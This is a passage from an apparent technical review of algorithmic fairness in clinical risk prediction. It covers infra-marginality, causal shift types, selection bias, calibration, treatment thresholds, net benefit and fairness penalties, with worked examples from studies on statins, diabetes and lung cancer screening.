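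Error rates can also differ between groups with the same prevalence if risk is spread differently within them. A third group of 1,000 people who all had a risk of 17.5% would have as many cases as group A, but the model would flag everyone, giving a sensitivity and a false positive rate of 100%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for hidden groups among patients whose chest X-rays a model had checked for an enlarged heart. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, and the paper correctly concludes that prevalence alone cannot account for the disparities. A range that wide calls for an investigation, but a different spread of risk could be part of the explanation.

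Corbett-Davies and Goel use the COMPAS data to show how equalising error rates can make decisions worse. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the best risk threshold for detention were 25%, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for one group and 31% for the other, so neither group would get the best threshold. A developer could also equalise the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the AUROC of their scores fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

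*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures this kind of damage as the share of people whose decision differs from the one a single threshold on true risk would produce. For group B, the 214 extra treatments bring that share to 21%. In the paper's experiments, the share was lower for more accurate models, and parity constraints often raised it. The measure requires each person's true risk, which clinics rarely know.

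Some lay people also think that a fair model can have unequal accuracy. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 85 people, who rated imaginary cancer detection models. The respondents preferred equal accuracy when they had no reason to think that one racial group was harder to diagnose. When they learned that separate models for each group had differed in accuracy, they often thought it fairer for the final model to keep that difference. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and data science groups, so patients may have different views.

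### Six ways that groups can differ

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) derives which criteria the best possible model would meet when groups differ in specified ways. It represents each situation as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

In three of the graphs, the model's inputs help to cause the outcome, as high blood pressure helps to cause strokes.

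- Covariate shift: the groups have different inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same risk. One group might have higher blood pressure, with any given reading carrying the same risk of stroke in both. Groups A and B can fit this pattern.
- Outcome shift: the groups have similar inputs, but the same inputs carry different risks because of something the model does not measure, such as air pollution.
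- Complex causal shift: both happen at once, as with family history in the colorectal cancer data that Zink and colleagues studied.

In the other three, the disease causes the inputs, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give clinical examples that fit these patterns.

- Label shift: the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a model that reads brain scans should take age into account.
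- Presentation shift: the disease is equally common but looks different. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later, the disease will look more advanced on their scans.
- Complex anticausal shift: the disease differs in both frequency and appearance. Breast cancer is rarer in men, and differences in tissue density also change how it shows up.

The table gives the criterion that an optimal model is sure to meet in each case. A model may meet others by luck.

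| Difference between groups | Model that ignores group | Model that uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibration within groups | Calibration within groups |
| Outcome shift | Neither calibration nor equalized odds | Calibration within groups |
| Complex causal shift | Neither | Calibration within groups |
| Label shift | Equalized odds | Calibration within groups |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Calibration within groups |
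| Complex anticausal shift | Neither | Calibration within groups |

Equalized odds holds in only one case, when a model does not use group membership under label shift, and there it leads to worse treatment decisions. In the earlier example, the two groups had prevalences of 20% and 5%, and 67% and 30% of flagged patients had the condition. If the flag came from an X-ray finding, a model that does not use group membership would give everyone with the finding a risk of 53%. With a treatment threshold of 50%, it would flag all of them, so its error rates would be equal, but it would send many people in the second group for treatment they should not have. A model that uses group membership would flag the finding only in the first group. This is the better decision for both groups, but it makes sensitivity 80% in the first group and zero in the second.

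Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory by simulating 70,000 people for each graph. Adding group membership as an input improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the other inputs already revealed a person's group. It also made the models well calibrated for each group. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions as the models improved, so a team watching only one could have mistaken a better model for a worse one.

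### Selection bias

These results assume that the data represent the patients on whom clinicians will use the model. Selection bias arises when some kinds of patient are more likely than others to enter the data. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. Patients appear in its training data only if they can get to a dermatology clinic, and access may differ by race.

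Some selection is harmless to an optimal model. If a hospital's records contain too many older patients but the model uses age, its risk estimates will still be right for the wider population. The estimates become biased when inclusion in the data depends on the outcome. If patients of a certain type have a true risk of 20%, and the data include 80% of those who are sick but only 40% of those who are healthy, their apparent risk will be 33%. A model that uses group membership will then be wrong by the same amount for patients with similar scores in both groups.

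Selection into the data is worse when it depends on both outcome and group. In one of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, the data captured 80% of healthy people in both groups, but 50% of sick people in one group and 25% in the other. At those rates, patients with a true risk of 20% would appear to have a risk of about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. With a 10% treatment threshold, only those in the first group would be treated. The model would still look perfectly calibrated when tested on data collected the same way. Parity and calibration checks cannot reveal this error without outside knowledge of who is missing from the data.

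### Poor data and missing measurements

Infra-marginality can become an excuse, since any team whose model does badly for one group can blame the spread of risk. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, give the best reply. They separate two causes of a performance gap: the model may be worse than it could be for one group, or the task may be harder in that group. They express this by splitting a group's expected squared prediction error into three parts:

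expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the distance between the model's average prediction, over many possible training samples, and the best possible prediction. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training sample to the next. Irreducible error remains even with the best possible prediction, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Training on too few patients from a group can increase bias and variance, but it cannot increase irreducible error.

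For some chest diseases, models that diagnose from X-rays did worse in women even when researchers trained them only on women. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue obscures part of the image. They also point out that women's hormone levels fluctuate more than men's, which makes some diagnoses harder if nobody measures the hormones.

The second example shows that "irreducible" means irreducible with the current inputs. Likewise, the "correct" risks in groups A and B are correct only given the current inputs. For example, a new blood test for group B could split the 500 people at 15% risk into 250 at 28% and 250 at 2%, and the 500 people at 5% risk into 50 at 32% and 450 at 2%.

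| Group B | People treated | Sick people treated | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 500 | 75 | 75% | 47% |
| Extra treatment at 5% risk | 714 | 86 | 86% | 70% |
| New blood test | 300 | 86 | 86% | 24% |

With the test, sensitivity matches group A's, and 200 fewer people receive treatment than with the original model. A team that accepted the original gap as a fact about group B would never have looked for the test. The strongest reason to keep measuring error rates by group is that a gap prompts a team to ask what the model lacks, even though closing the gap is a poor goal.

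Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that bad data can distort risk estimates. They recommend representative training data and, where an input means different things in different groups, a model that takes group into account. They object to forcing error rates to be equal, which leaves the bad data in place. Petersen and colleagues also warn that when a task really is harder in one group, forcing equal error rates makes predictions worse for the other group, an effect known as levelling down.

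### How to tell the causes apart

One method is to compare groups after adjusting for differences in their patients. Suppose a model is accurate for 90% of patients under 65 and 70% of older patients, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of one group is under 65 and 40% of the other, overall accuracy will be 86% in the first and 78% in the second. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the whole population to match the mix of patients in the group of interest. Here, reweighting by age gives an expected accuracy of 78% for the second group. The model achieves that accuracy, so age explains the gap. If its actual accuracy in that group were 72%, six points would remain unexplained.

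The same calculation can test conditional independence, meaning whether group membership is still informative once some other variable is known. Weighting by a model's inputs, when those exclude group, tests whether people with the same inputs have the same risk in every group, and weighting by the risk score tests this for people with the same score. Pfohl and colleagues applied this method to Californian census data. Differences in inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting who earned over $50,000, but generally not in predicting who had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group.

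A performance gap between groups can be explained and still be unacceptable. The model in the age example may do badly for older patients because its training data included few of them. Weighting by age would hide that defect, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a poorly fitted model from a hard task.

A model can also score higher for one group partly because that group is more varied, which makes its patients easier to rank. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts who will keep using opioids after surgery. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the data. The Black patients varied more in predicted risk, illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage. When the researchers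 compared them with similar White patients, the AUROC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the matching.

After matching, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. Matching removed only about a third to a half of the gap, so the loss of significance partly reflects the smaller sample. Earlier research had found that Black patients have worse access to opioids, so the high AUROC is not evidence that the data are fair to them.

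Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested models that read lung scans in two stages. They first looked for gaps in performance between groups. At a threshold that gave 90% specificity overall, one model had a sensitivity of 39% for Black participants and 69% for White participants. They then took the ten clinical characteristics that differed most between the groups, from a list that included smoking, work history and earlier illnesses, and compared the groups again among people with and without each characteristic.

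The available characteristics did not explain the gap, and the paper concludes that it may be an unfair bias. The result is worrying but imprecise, because only 28 of the cancerous scans came from Black participants. The plausible range for the model's sensitivity in this group is 23% to 59%. Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss a combination that helps explain the gap.

A team that suspects it has too little data on a group can add more and check whether the model improves for that group. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes this test for patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, the group for which one model performed worst. The researchers retrained the model with more and more of these patients while holding the rest of the data fixed. Its AUROC for the group improved, and with about 2,000 training examples it would have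 matched the AUROC for many other groups. If the AUROC had not improved, the researchers would have had reason to look for better measurements instead.

A plausible explanation for unequal error rates can be wrong. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced one gap between men and women in detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Breast tissue had seemed a good explanation for this kind of gap, but the model had learned to recognise the drain, a shortcut that doesn't help with patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet.

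Jones and colleagues show that a difference in prevalence due to biology and one due to unequal access to care can look identical in the data. When they do, someone who knows how the clinic works has to determine the cause.

### Why calibration is a weak guarantee too

Calibration within groups is not a sufficient test of fairness. An optimal model that uses group membership always passes it when the data are representative, but so can a poor model. Suppose a group of 1,000 people contains 200 with a 30% risk of a condition and 800 with a 2.5% risk, for an overall prevalence of 8%. A model that gives everyone a score of 8% is perfectly calibrated, because 8% of the people who receive that score have the condition. With a treatment threshold of 10%, nobody in the group gets treatment, including the 200 who need it most. A model that used individual information would flag those 200 and find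 60 of the 80 cases.

Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A bank could base its risk scores only on postcode and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in the same postcode defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who lived in high-risk areas. Developers can produce the same effect by accident when they leave out important predictors. In medicine, this could happen to patients who have had little care, because their sparse records give the model little information beyond the average for people like them.

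Risk categories can have a similar problem. A hospital might sort patients into low, medium and high risk, using different cut-offs for two groups so that each category has the same average risk in both. The categories would be calibrated, but patients in one group would have to be sicker than patients in the other to count as high risk.

Checking calibration in smaller groups makes this easier to detect. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) presents a method that repeatedly splits patients by characteristics such as age and blood pressure to find groups in which predicted and observed risk differ. It could detect the flaw in the uniform score of 8% if the records contained something that distinguished the 200 high-risk people from the rest. The method also has to account for treatment, because if clinicians treat one group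 more often and the treatment works, fewer of its members will fall ill and an accurate model will appear to overestimate their risk.

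## Thresholds and the value of each error

Sensitivity counts every missed case equally, whether the condition is a fatal cancer or a mild infection. The false positive rate gives a needless blood test the same weight as needless surgery, and calibration does not measure consequences at all. To judge whether a model helps a group of patients, a team has to put a value on each kind of result. Those values also determine the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

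### Deriving the threshold from four values

The method goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which used decision analysis to work out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should test for it or treat it. Each patient ends up in one of the four cells of the confusion matrix, and each cell has a utility, a number for how well the patient fares:

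- a: sick and treated (true positive)
- b: healthy and treated (false positive)
- c: sick and untreated (false negative)
- d: healthy and untreated (true negative)

For a patient whose risk is r, treatment has an expected utility of ra + (1 − r)b, and no treatment has an expected utility of rc + (1 − r)d. The optimal threshold, t, is the risk at which the two are equal. Rearranging gives

t / (1 − t) = (d − b) / (a − c)

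Here d − b is the harm of treating a healthy person, and a − c is the benefit of treating a sick one. The threshold is therefore the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using costs. A disease costs 15 if doctors find and treat it and 95 if they miss it. A needless intervention costs 5, and leaving a healthy person alone costs nothing. Intervening therefore lowers the cost by 80 for a sick patient and raises it by 5 for a healthy one. This means one missed case does as much harm as 16 needless interventions, and the risk threshold for intervening is 5/85, or about 6%.

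A person's threshold also shows how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The threshold depends only on the two differences in utility, so it doesn't reflect who is worse off to begin with. Someone in poor health for other reasons may have a lower utility in all four cells than a fitter person, but they have the same threshold if treatment would help and harm them both by the same amounts.

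### When groups should share a threshold

The optimal threshold applies to a patient's true risk, so if a model is calibrated within groups, groups with the same utilities should have the same threshold. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) derives this result and extends it to miscalibrated models, for which the right cut-off is the score at which the true risk equals t. If patients in one group who score 7% have a true risk of 10%, a clinic that wants to treat at a true risk of 10% should use a cut-off of 7% for that group. The clinic then treats both groups at the same true risk, even though their score cut-offs differ.

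A shared threshold usually produces unequal sensitivity, and the differences can be large. Young, Katki and colleagues (2025), in *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups in Lung Cancer*, used a model that predicts how many days of life a person would gain from three annual lung scans. They applied it to survey data on 6,915 Americans aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. For each group, the table gives the share of the potential gain in life that a single threshold of 16.2 days would capture, and the threshold that would raise that share to 65%.

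| Group | Share captured at 16.2 days | Threshold needed to capture 65% |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 60% | 13.8 days |
| Non-Hispanic White | 54% | 12.6 days |
| Asian American | 35% | 7.3 days |
| Hispanic American | 26% | 6.5 days |

Under the second policy, a Hispanic American who stood to gain 7 days would qualify for screening, while an African American who stood to gain 13 days would not. The figures depend on the assumption that scans reduce lung cancer deaths by the same proportion in every group. They also depend on the model's predictions, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that current models do not work equally well for everyone.

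Groups need different thresholds if treatment helps or harms them differently. For preventive treatments, Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001) express the minimum risk that justifies treatment as

t = 1 / (threshold number needed to treat × relative risk reduction)

The threshold number needed to treat is the largest number of people someone would treat to prevent one event, given the side effects and costs. The relative risk reduction is the proportion by which treatment lowers the risk. Pfohl, Xu and their co-authors estimated this reduction at 27.5% for ten years of a moderate-intensity statin. With that figure, a 7.5% threshold implies a willingness to treat about 48 people to prevent one heart attack or stroke. If the drug reduced risk by only 15% in some group, someone equally willing to treat would set that group's threshold at about 14%. A patient who minded the side effects twice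 as much as others would have a threshold of 15%, even if the drug worked as well as usual.

The reason for a difference in treatment effects also matters. If a statin works less well in one group because its members cannot afford refills, raising the group's treatment threshold would offer less treatment to people who already have poor access to it, while making refills cheaper would address the cause.

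### Judging statin models at the guideline's thresholds

In 2022, researchers used the American statin guideline then in force to test what a shared threshold implies for fairness. The guideline recommended considering a statin when ten-year risk exceeded 7.5% and a high-intensity statin when it exceeded 20%. They reasoned that if these thresholds balance benefit and harm correctly for every group, a fair model's scores need to be accurate at both thresholds in every group.

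One study used data on 25,619 people from six American cohort studies, grouped by sex and by whether they were Black or non-Black. The researchers built three models: an ordinary one, one recalibrated separately for each group, and one trained with a penalty for unequal error rates at two risk thresholds. They then estimated the actual risk of people whose scores fell exactly on a threshold.

| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
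|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Penalised for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

A doctor following the guideline with the third model would have considered statins for people at about 4% risk, but high-intensity treatment only at about 44%. The second figure has a plausible range of 33% to 54%, but even the lower end is far above 20%. The model's AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.827 for the ordinary model, so a team that checked only how well it ranked patients would have missed the problem.

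Recalibration made the average score accurate at both thresholds. It also widened the differences between groups in the rate of missed cases, so a team that judged fairness by error rates could have rejected the version that best fitted the guideline overall. But at the 20% threshold, recalibration moved the scores for Black men from about 3 percentage points too high to about 7 points too low, perhaps because few people in the recalibration sample had risks that high.

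A published revision of the guideline's equations produced scores that were accurate on average at the 7.5% threshold, but its errors varied more from group to group than the ordinary model's did. American guidelines now use new equations and lower thresholds, so these figures are dated, but the method would work equally well at 3% and 5%.

### Net benefit

Once a team has a threshold, it can add up the gains and harms for a whole group. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced the usual way to do this. For a group of N patients, the average utility is

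U = (a × TP + b × FP + c × FN + d × TN) / N

If p is the prevalence, there are pN sick patients, so FN = pN − TP. Similarly, TN = (1 − p)N − FP. Substituting these and using the formula for the threshold gives

U = d − (d − c)p + (a − c) × [TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)]

The part in square brackets is the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is the share of patients the model flags correctly minus a weighted share of patients it flags wrongly. The weight is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a 10% threshold the weight is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. A net benefit of 20 per 1,000 is as good as finding 20 sick patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

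In the earlier example, the model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups, whose prevalences were 20% and 5%. Suppose the flag comes from a yes-or-no finding on a scan, so the model flags the same patients whatever treatment follows. A 10% threshold then represents a fairly safe treatment, and a 30% threshold one that does more harm relative to its benefit.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group 1 | Group 2 |
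|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 80 | 95 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 160 − 80 × 1/9 = 151 | 40 − 95 × 1/9 = 29 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 160 − 80 × 3/7 = 126 | 40 − 95 × 3/7 = about −1 |

The model satisfies equalized odds in both cases. With the safer treatment, both groups gain, but group 1 gains about five times as much. With the riskier treatment, group 1 still gains, while group 2 would be slightly better off without the model.

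A model has a positive net benefit exactly when the share of flagged patients who have the condition, called the positive predictive value, is higher than the threshold (Hoessly, 2026, *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*). This explains the result, because the positive predictive value is 67% in group 1 but 29.6% in group 2, just below the 30% threshold.

A model should also do better than treating everyone. Hoessly shows that it does so exactly when the share of unflagged patients who have the condition is below the threshold. In the example, that share is about 5% in group 1 and 1% in group 2, so in both groups the model does better than treating everyone at either threshold.

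### Subgroup net benefit

Net benefit works well for comparing models within one group, but it can mislead when used to compare groups because it leaves out d − (d − c)p, the group's average utility when nobody is treated. Within a group, this term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which model is best, but the term varies between groups. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in both groups above, even though it leaves 200 people per 1,000 sick and untreated in one group and 50 in the other.

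Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put prevalence back into the formula. They set the utility of a healthy, untreated person at 1 and that of a sick, untreated person at 0, which gives

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

The treatment weight, λ, equals (a − c)/(d − c), the share of the loss from illness that treatment prevents. It is 1 for a complete cure and 0 for a useless treatment. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest setting λ to the relative risk reduction for the condition itself or for a related harm, such as death. A subgroup net benefit of 1 means the condition places no burden on the group, and 0 means everyone has it and nobody receives treatment.

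With a treatment weight of 0.5, the two groups would have these values per 1,000 patients:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 800.0 | 950.0 | 150.0 |
| Model with a 10% threshold | 875.6 | 964.7 | 89.2 |
| Model with a 30% threshold | 862.9 | 949.6 | 86.8 |

The model narrows the gap in both cases because group 1 has more illness and gains more from treatment. But the gap is smallest in the last row, where group 1 gains less than it does with the safer treatment and group 2 is worse off than with no model. A team therefore needs to look at each group's outcomes as well as the gap between them.

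Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to two models built with data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that clinicians could refer people at high risk to a diet and exercise programme. They used a threshold of 15%, based on clinical practice, and a treatment weight of 0.58, the relative risk reduction in a trial of such a programme. The table shows the results per 10,000 people for a model that included ethnicity.

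| Ethnic group | Developed diabetes within five years | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the gap between the white and Asian groups narrowed by 48 per 10,000 (plausible range 32 to 66), only about a ninth of the original gap of 421. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group, which lowered that group's net benefit by 32 per 10,000, so more than half of its gain depended on including ethnicity.

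The researchers also tried choosing 5% of people at random. This narrowed the white-Asian gap by 25 per 10,000, but it did so by harming both groups. Under Hoessly's rule, random selection does harm here because the people chosen develop diabetes at about the same rate as their whole group, and even in the Asian group that rate was 6.2%, far below the 15% threshold. The harm was greater in the white group because even fewer of those chosen would have developed diabetes. A team that measured only the gap would have counted this levelling down as progress.

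These modelled gains assume that everyone the model flags enters the programme. If only half of the flagged Asian participants attended, and attendance did not depend on risk, that group's gain would fall from 55 to about 28. If all flagged white participants still attended, the gap would narrow by only about 21.

### When there are not enough scans

The second UK Biobank model predicted lung cancer within six years, to help decide who should have a CT scan. The threshold was 1.5%, and the treatment weight, an estimate of how much screening reduces lung cancer deaths, was 0.20. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared five equal-sized groups, ranked by the deprivation of the area where people lived. Lung cancer was about three times as common in the most deprived fifth as in the least deprived.

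Without a limit on scans, the model flagged just under 5% of people and benefited every group. The most deprived fifth gained the most, at 5.0 per 10,000, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups fell from 42 to 38. The best threshold for each group was also the best for the total, so there was no trade-off between helping the poorest people and helping the population as a whole. Random screening again narrowed the gaps slightly while harming every group.

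The researchers then supposed that the health service could scan only 3% or 1% of people, so it would have to raise the threshold for at least some people. It could choose the thresholds that produced the most benefit overall, or keep the threshold for the most deprived fifth closer to 1.5% and raise it further for everyone else. The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds and kept those on the Pareto front, where no other pair produced more benefit both overall and for the most deprived fifth.

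| Limit on scans | Range of overall benefit along the front, per 10,000 | Range of benefit to the most deprived fifth, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of people | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 1% of people | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Under the 3% limit, moving from one end of the front to the other would reduce the gain for the whole population by 0.8 per 10,000 and increase it for the most deprived fifth by 4.2. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe the overall loss as very small. It is very small in absolute terms, but so are all the gains from this model. The overall figure also includes the improvement for the most deprived fifth, so the other four-fifths would lose about 2 per 10,000 on average. The formula cannot determine whether that exchange is just. The researchers point out that the health service could avoid much of the dilemma by paying for more scans.

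### What the calculations assume

Both measures assume that utilities are the same for everyone in a group, or across all the groups that a team combines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, show what can go wrong when utilities differ. Net benefit is measured in units of a − c, the good that treatment does for a sick patient. If a − c differs between two groups, their net benefits are in different units and cannot simply be added.

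In one example with two groups of equal size, treatment raises a sick patient's quality of life by 60 points in the first group and 45 in the second. It lowers a healthy patient's by 4 points in the first and 3 in the second. The ratio of harm to benefit is the same, so both groups have a treatment threshold of 6.25%. Overall, a model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone (0.4693 against 0.4667). But compared with treating everyone, using the model lowers average quality of life by 1.04 points in the first group and raises it by 1.02 in the second, so patients are slightly worse off on average.

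Wang and colleagues also examined SCORE2, a European calculator of cardiovascular risk, at a threshold of 3%. Compared with giving everyone cholesterol-lowering drugs, using the calculator raised net benefit by 3.45 per 1,000 among women and lowered it by 1.60 among men, for an average gain of 0.92. A meta-analysis of trials found that the drugs reduced major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women for a given fall in cholesterol. After the researchers weighted the results by these effects, using the calculator still had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, but it would have had a lower one if the reduction in women had been 12%. Estimates of treatment effects in subgroups are often too imprecise to distinguish 12% from 15%.

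Wang and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, not clinical advice, and note that recalibration would probably remove the loss among men. The case also assumes that if the drugs help women about half as much as men, they also harm women about half as much. A shared threshold is right only under that assumption. If the harms were equal, women would need a higher threshold.

Subgroup net benefit has a similar weakness because its unit is d − c, the difference in value between being healthy and being sick and untreated. If untreated diabetes does more damage in one ethnic group, perhaps because its members get worse care for complications, the same 10-point gain is worth more in that group. The measure also understates the burden on groups whose cases often go unrecorded.

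Using a constant relative risk reduction also means assuming that the benefit of treatment rises in proportion to risk. This assumption fails when a patient's high risk comes from something the treatment cannot change. Pfohl, Xu and their co-authors also assume that a statin does the same harm at every level of risk. If frail patients have both a higher risk of heart attack and more side effects, a single threshold could lead to overtreatment. The treatment weight may vary too. If screening reduced lung cancer deaths by 15% instead of 20% in the most deprived fifth, that group's gain would fall from 5.0 to about 3.8 per 10,000 at the same threshold.

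Someone also has to decide how much each error matters. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors tend to judge outcomes differently from patients, and hold that patients' views ultimately matter more. A decision curve, which plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, shows whether such a disagreement affects the conclusion. In the two-group example, the model has a positive net benefit at any threshold below about 67% in group 1 and below about 30% in group 2. People who disagree about whether the threshold should be 10% or 20% can therefore agree that the model is better than treating nobody in both groups. If they disagree about whether it should be 20% or 40%, they will reach opposite conclusions for group 2.

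The same error may also harm patients in one group more than in another. Suppose 10% is the right threshold for group 1, but a false alarm harms group 2's patients four times as much because they lose pay and travel a long way for further tests. Their threshold would be about 31%. A team that asked only group 1's patients about false alarms would report a net benefit of 29 per 1,000 for group 2, when the true figure would be about minus 2.

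## What happens when a model is trained or adjusted to satisfy parity

A developer who finds that a model has unequal error rates can change the model, or the rules for using it, until the rates match. Free software can do this with a few lines of code. Since 2020, researchers have run large experiments to measure how these changes affect predictions and, in one case, the expected benefit of treatment.

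### Penalties, thresholds and lotteries

In medical imaging, developers most often try to reduce unfairness by intervening during training. The systematic review *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* found this approach in 24 of 43 attempts.

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows when a sick patient gets a low score or a healthy patient gets a high one. To impose parity, the developer adds a penalty:

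quantity to minimise = average loss + λ × gap between groups

For equalized odds, the gap is measured by comparing the scores of sick patients in each group with those of all sick patients, and likewise for healthy patients. One version squares the difference in average scores. If sick patients average 30% in one group and 40% overall, that adds 0.01 to the gap. Another version uses the whole distribution of scores. If the distributions match, error rates are equal at every threshold. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the penalty has no effect, and higher values give parity more weight relative to accuracy.

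In a variant called adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict each patient's group from the first network's output or internal calculations. Training penalizes the first network when those predictions are correct.

The other main approach keeps the model as it is and changes how its scores are turned into decisions. A separate threshold for each group can equalise one rate, such as sensitivity. Equalized odds requires two rates to match, which thresholds alone usually cannot achieve. Hardt, Price and Srebro therefore also allowed some decisions to be random.

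In the earlier example, a 10% threshold gave group A a sensitivity of 86% and a false positive rate of 42%, and gave group B a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 47%. The scores separate sick people from healthy ones less well in group B, so no rule based on the scores can give group B the same rates as group A.

However, a lottery can give group A the same rates as group B. The clinic would treat a random 84% of group A's 500 high-risk people and a random 20% of its 500 low-risk people. About 79 people at 30% risk would lose their treatment, and 100 people at 5% risk would get a treatment that does them more harm than good on average. Group A's missed cases would rise from 25 to 44, and nothing would change for group B.

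### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can instead try to make the model as good as possible for the group it serves worst. Researchers call this minimax fairness, because it minimises the maximum error. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 20% in two groups, and another has 25% in both. The second model satisfies parity, but minimax fairness favours the first, which has a lower error rate in both groups.

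A common algorithm for this, GroupDRO, gives each group a weight and updates it throughout training. Each update multiplies the weight by e^(η × the group's loss), then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The developer sets η, which controls how fast the weights change. With η at 1, two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to weights of about 55% and 45%. The next round of training puts more emphasis on the first group.

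Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, point out that a developer can always turn a minimax-fair model into one with parity by making it worse for the better-served groups. The reverse is much harder. A simpler alternative to both is balanced sampling, which trains the model more often on patients from small groups.

### The effect on accuracy

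*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) was one of the first large tests of fairness penalties in medicine. It used records from 198,644 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, 8.1 million patients in an American insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping. They tested six penalties at ten strengths on each combination.

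With few exceptions, penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity made predictions worse in every group, and stronger penalties made them even worse. Calibration generally got worse too. The penalties usually narrowed the gap they targeted, but in the Stanford readmission model, one type of equal opportunity penalty, at its strongest, widened the gap between men and women from 0.0056 to 0.0069 on the researchers' scale.

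Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. In the same readmission model, one penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Black patients made up only 4% of the Stanford data, so the penalty may have reduced the model's reliance on patterns that held mainly in larger groups. The researchers acknowledge that treating parity as a strict constraint instead of a penalty might have preserved more accuracy.

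### The effect on statin decisions

A less accurate model can still lead to the same treatment decisions, so accuracy alone does not show whether patients are worse off. In the 2022 study that made the case for a shared threshold, Pfohl and colleagues also measured net benefit. They used insurance claims from people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease and no earlier statin prescription. The models predicted who would have a heart attack or stroke, or die of coronary heart disease, within ten years. Many people died, left the insurer or started a statin within that time, so the researchers gave extra weight to comparable people with complete follow-up.

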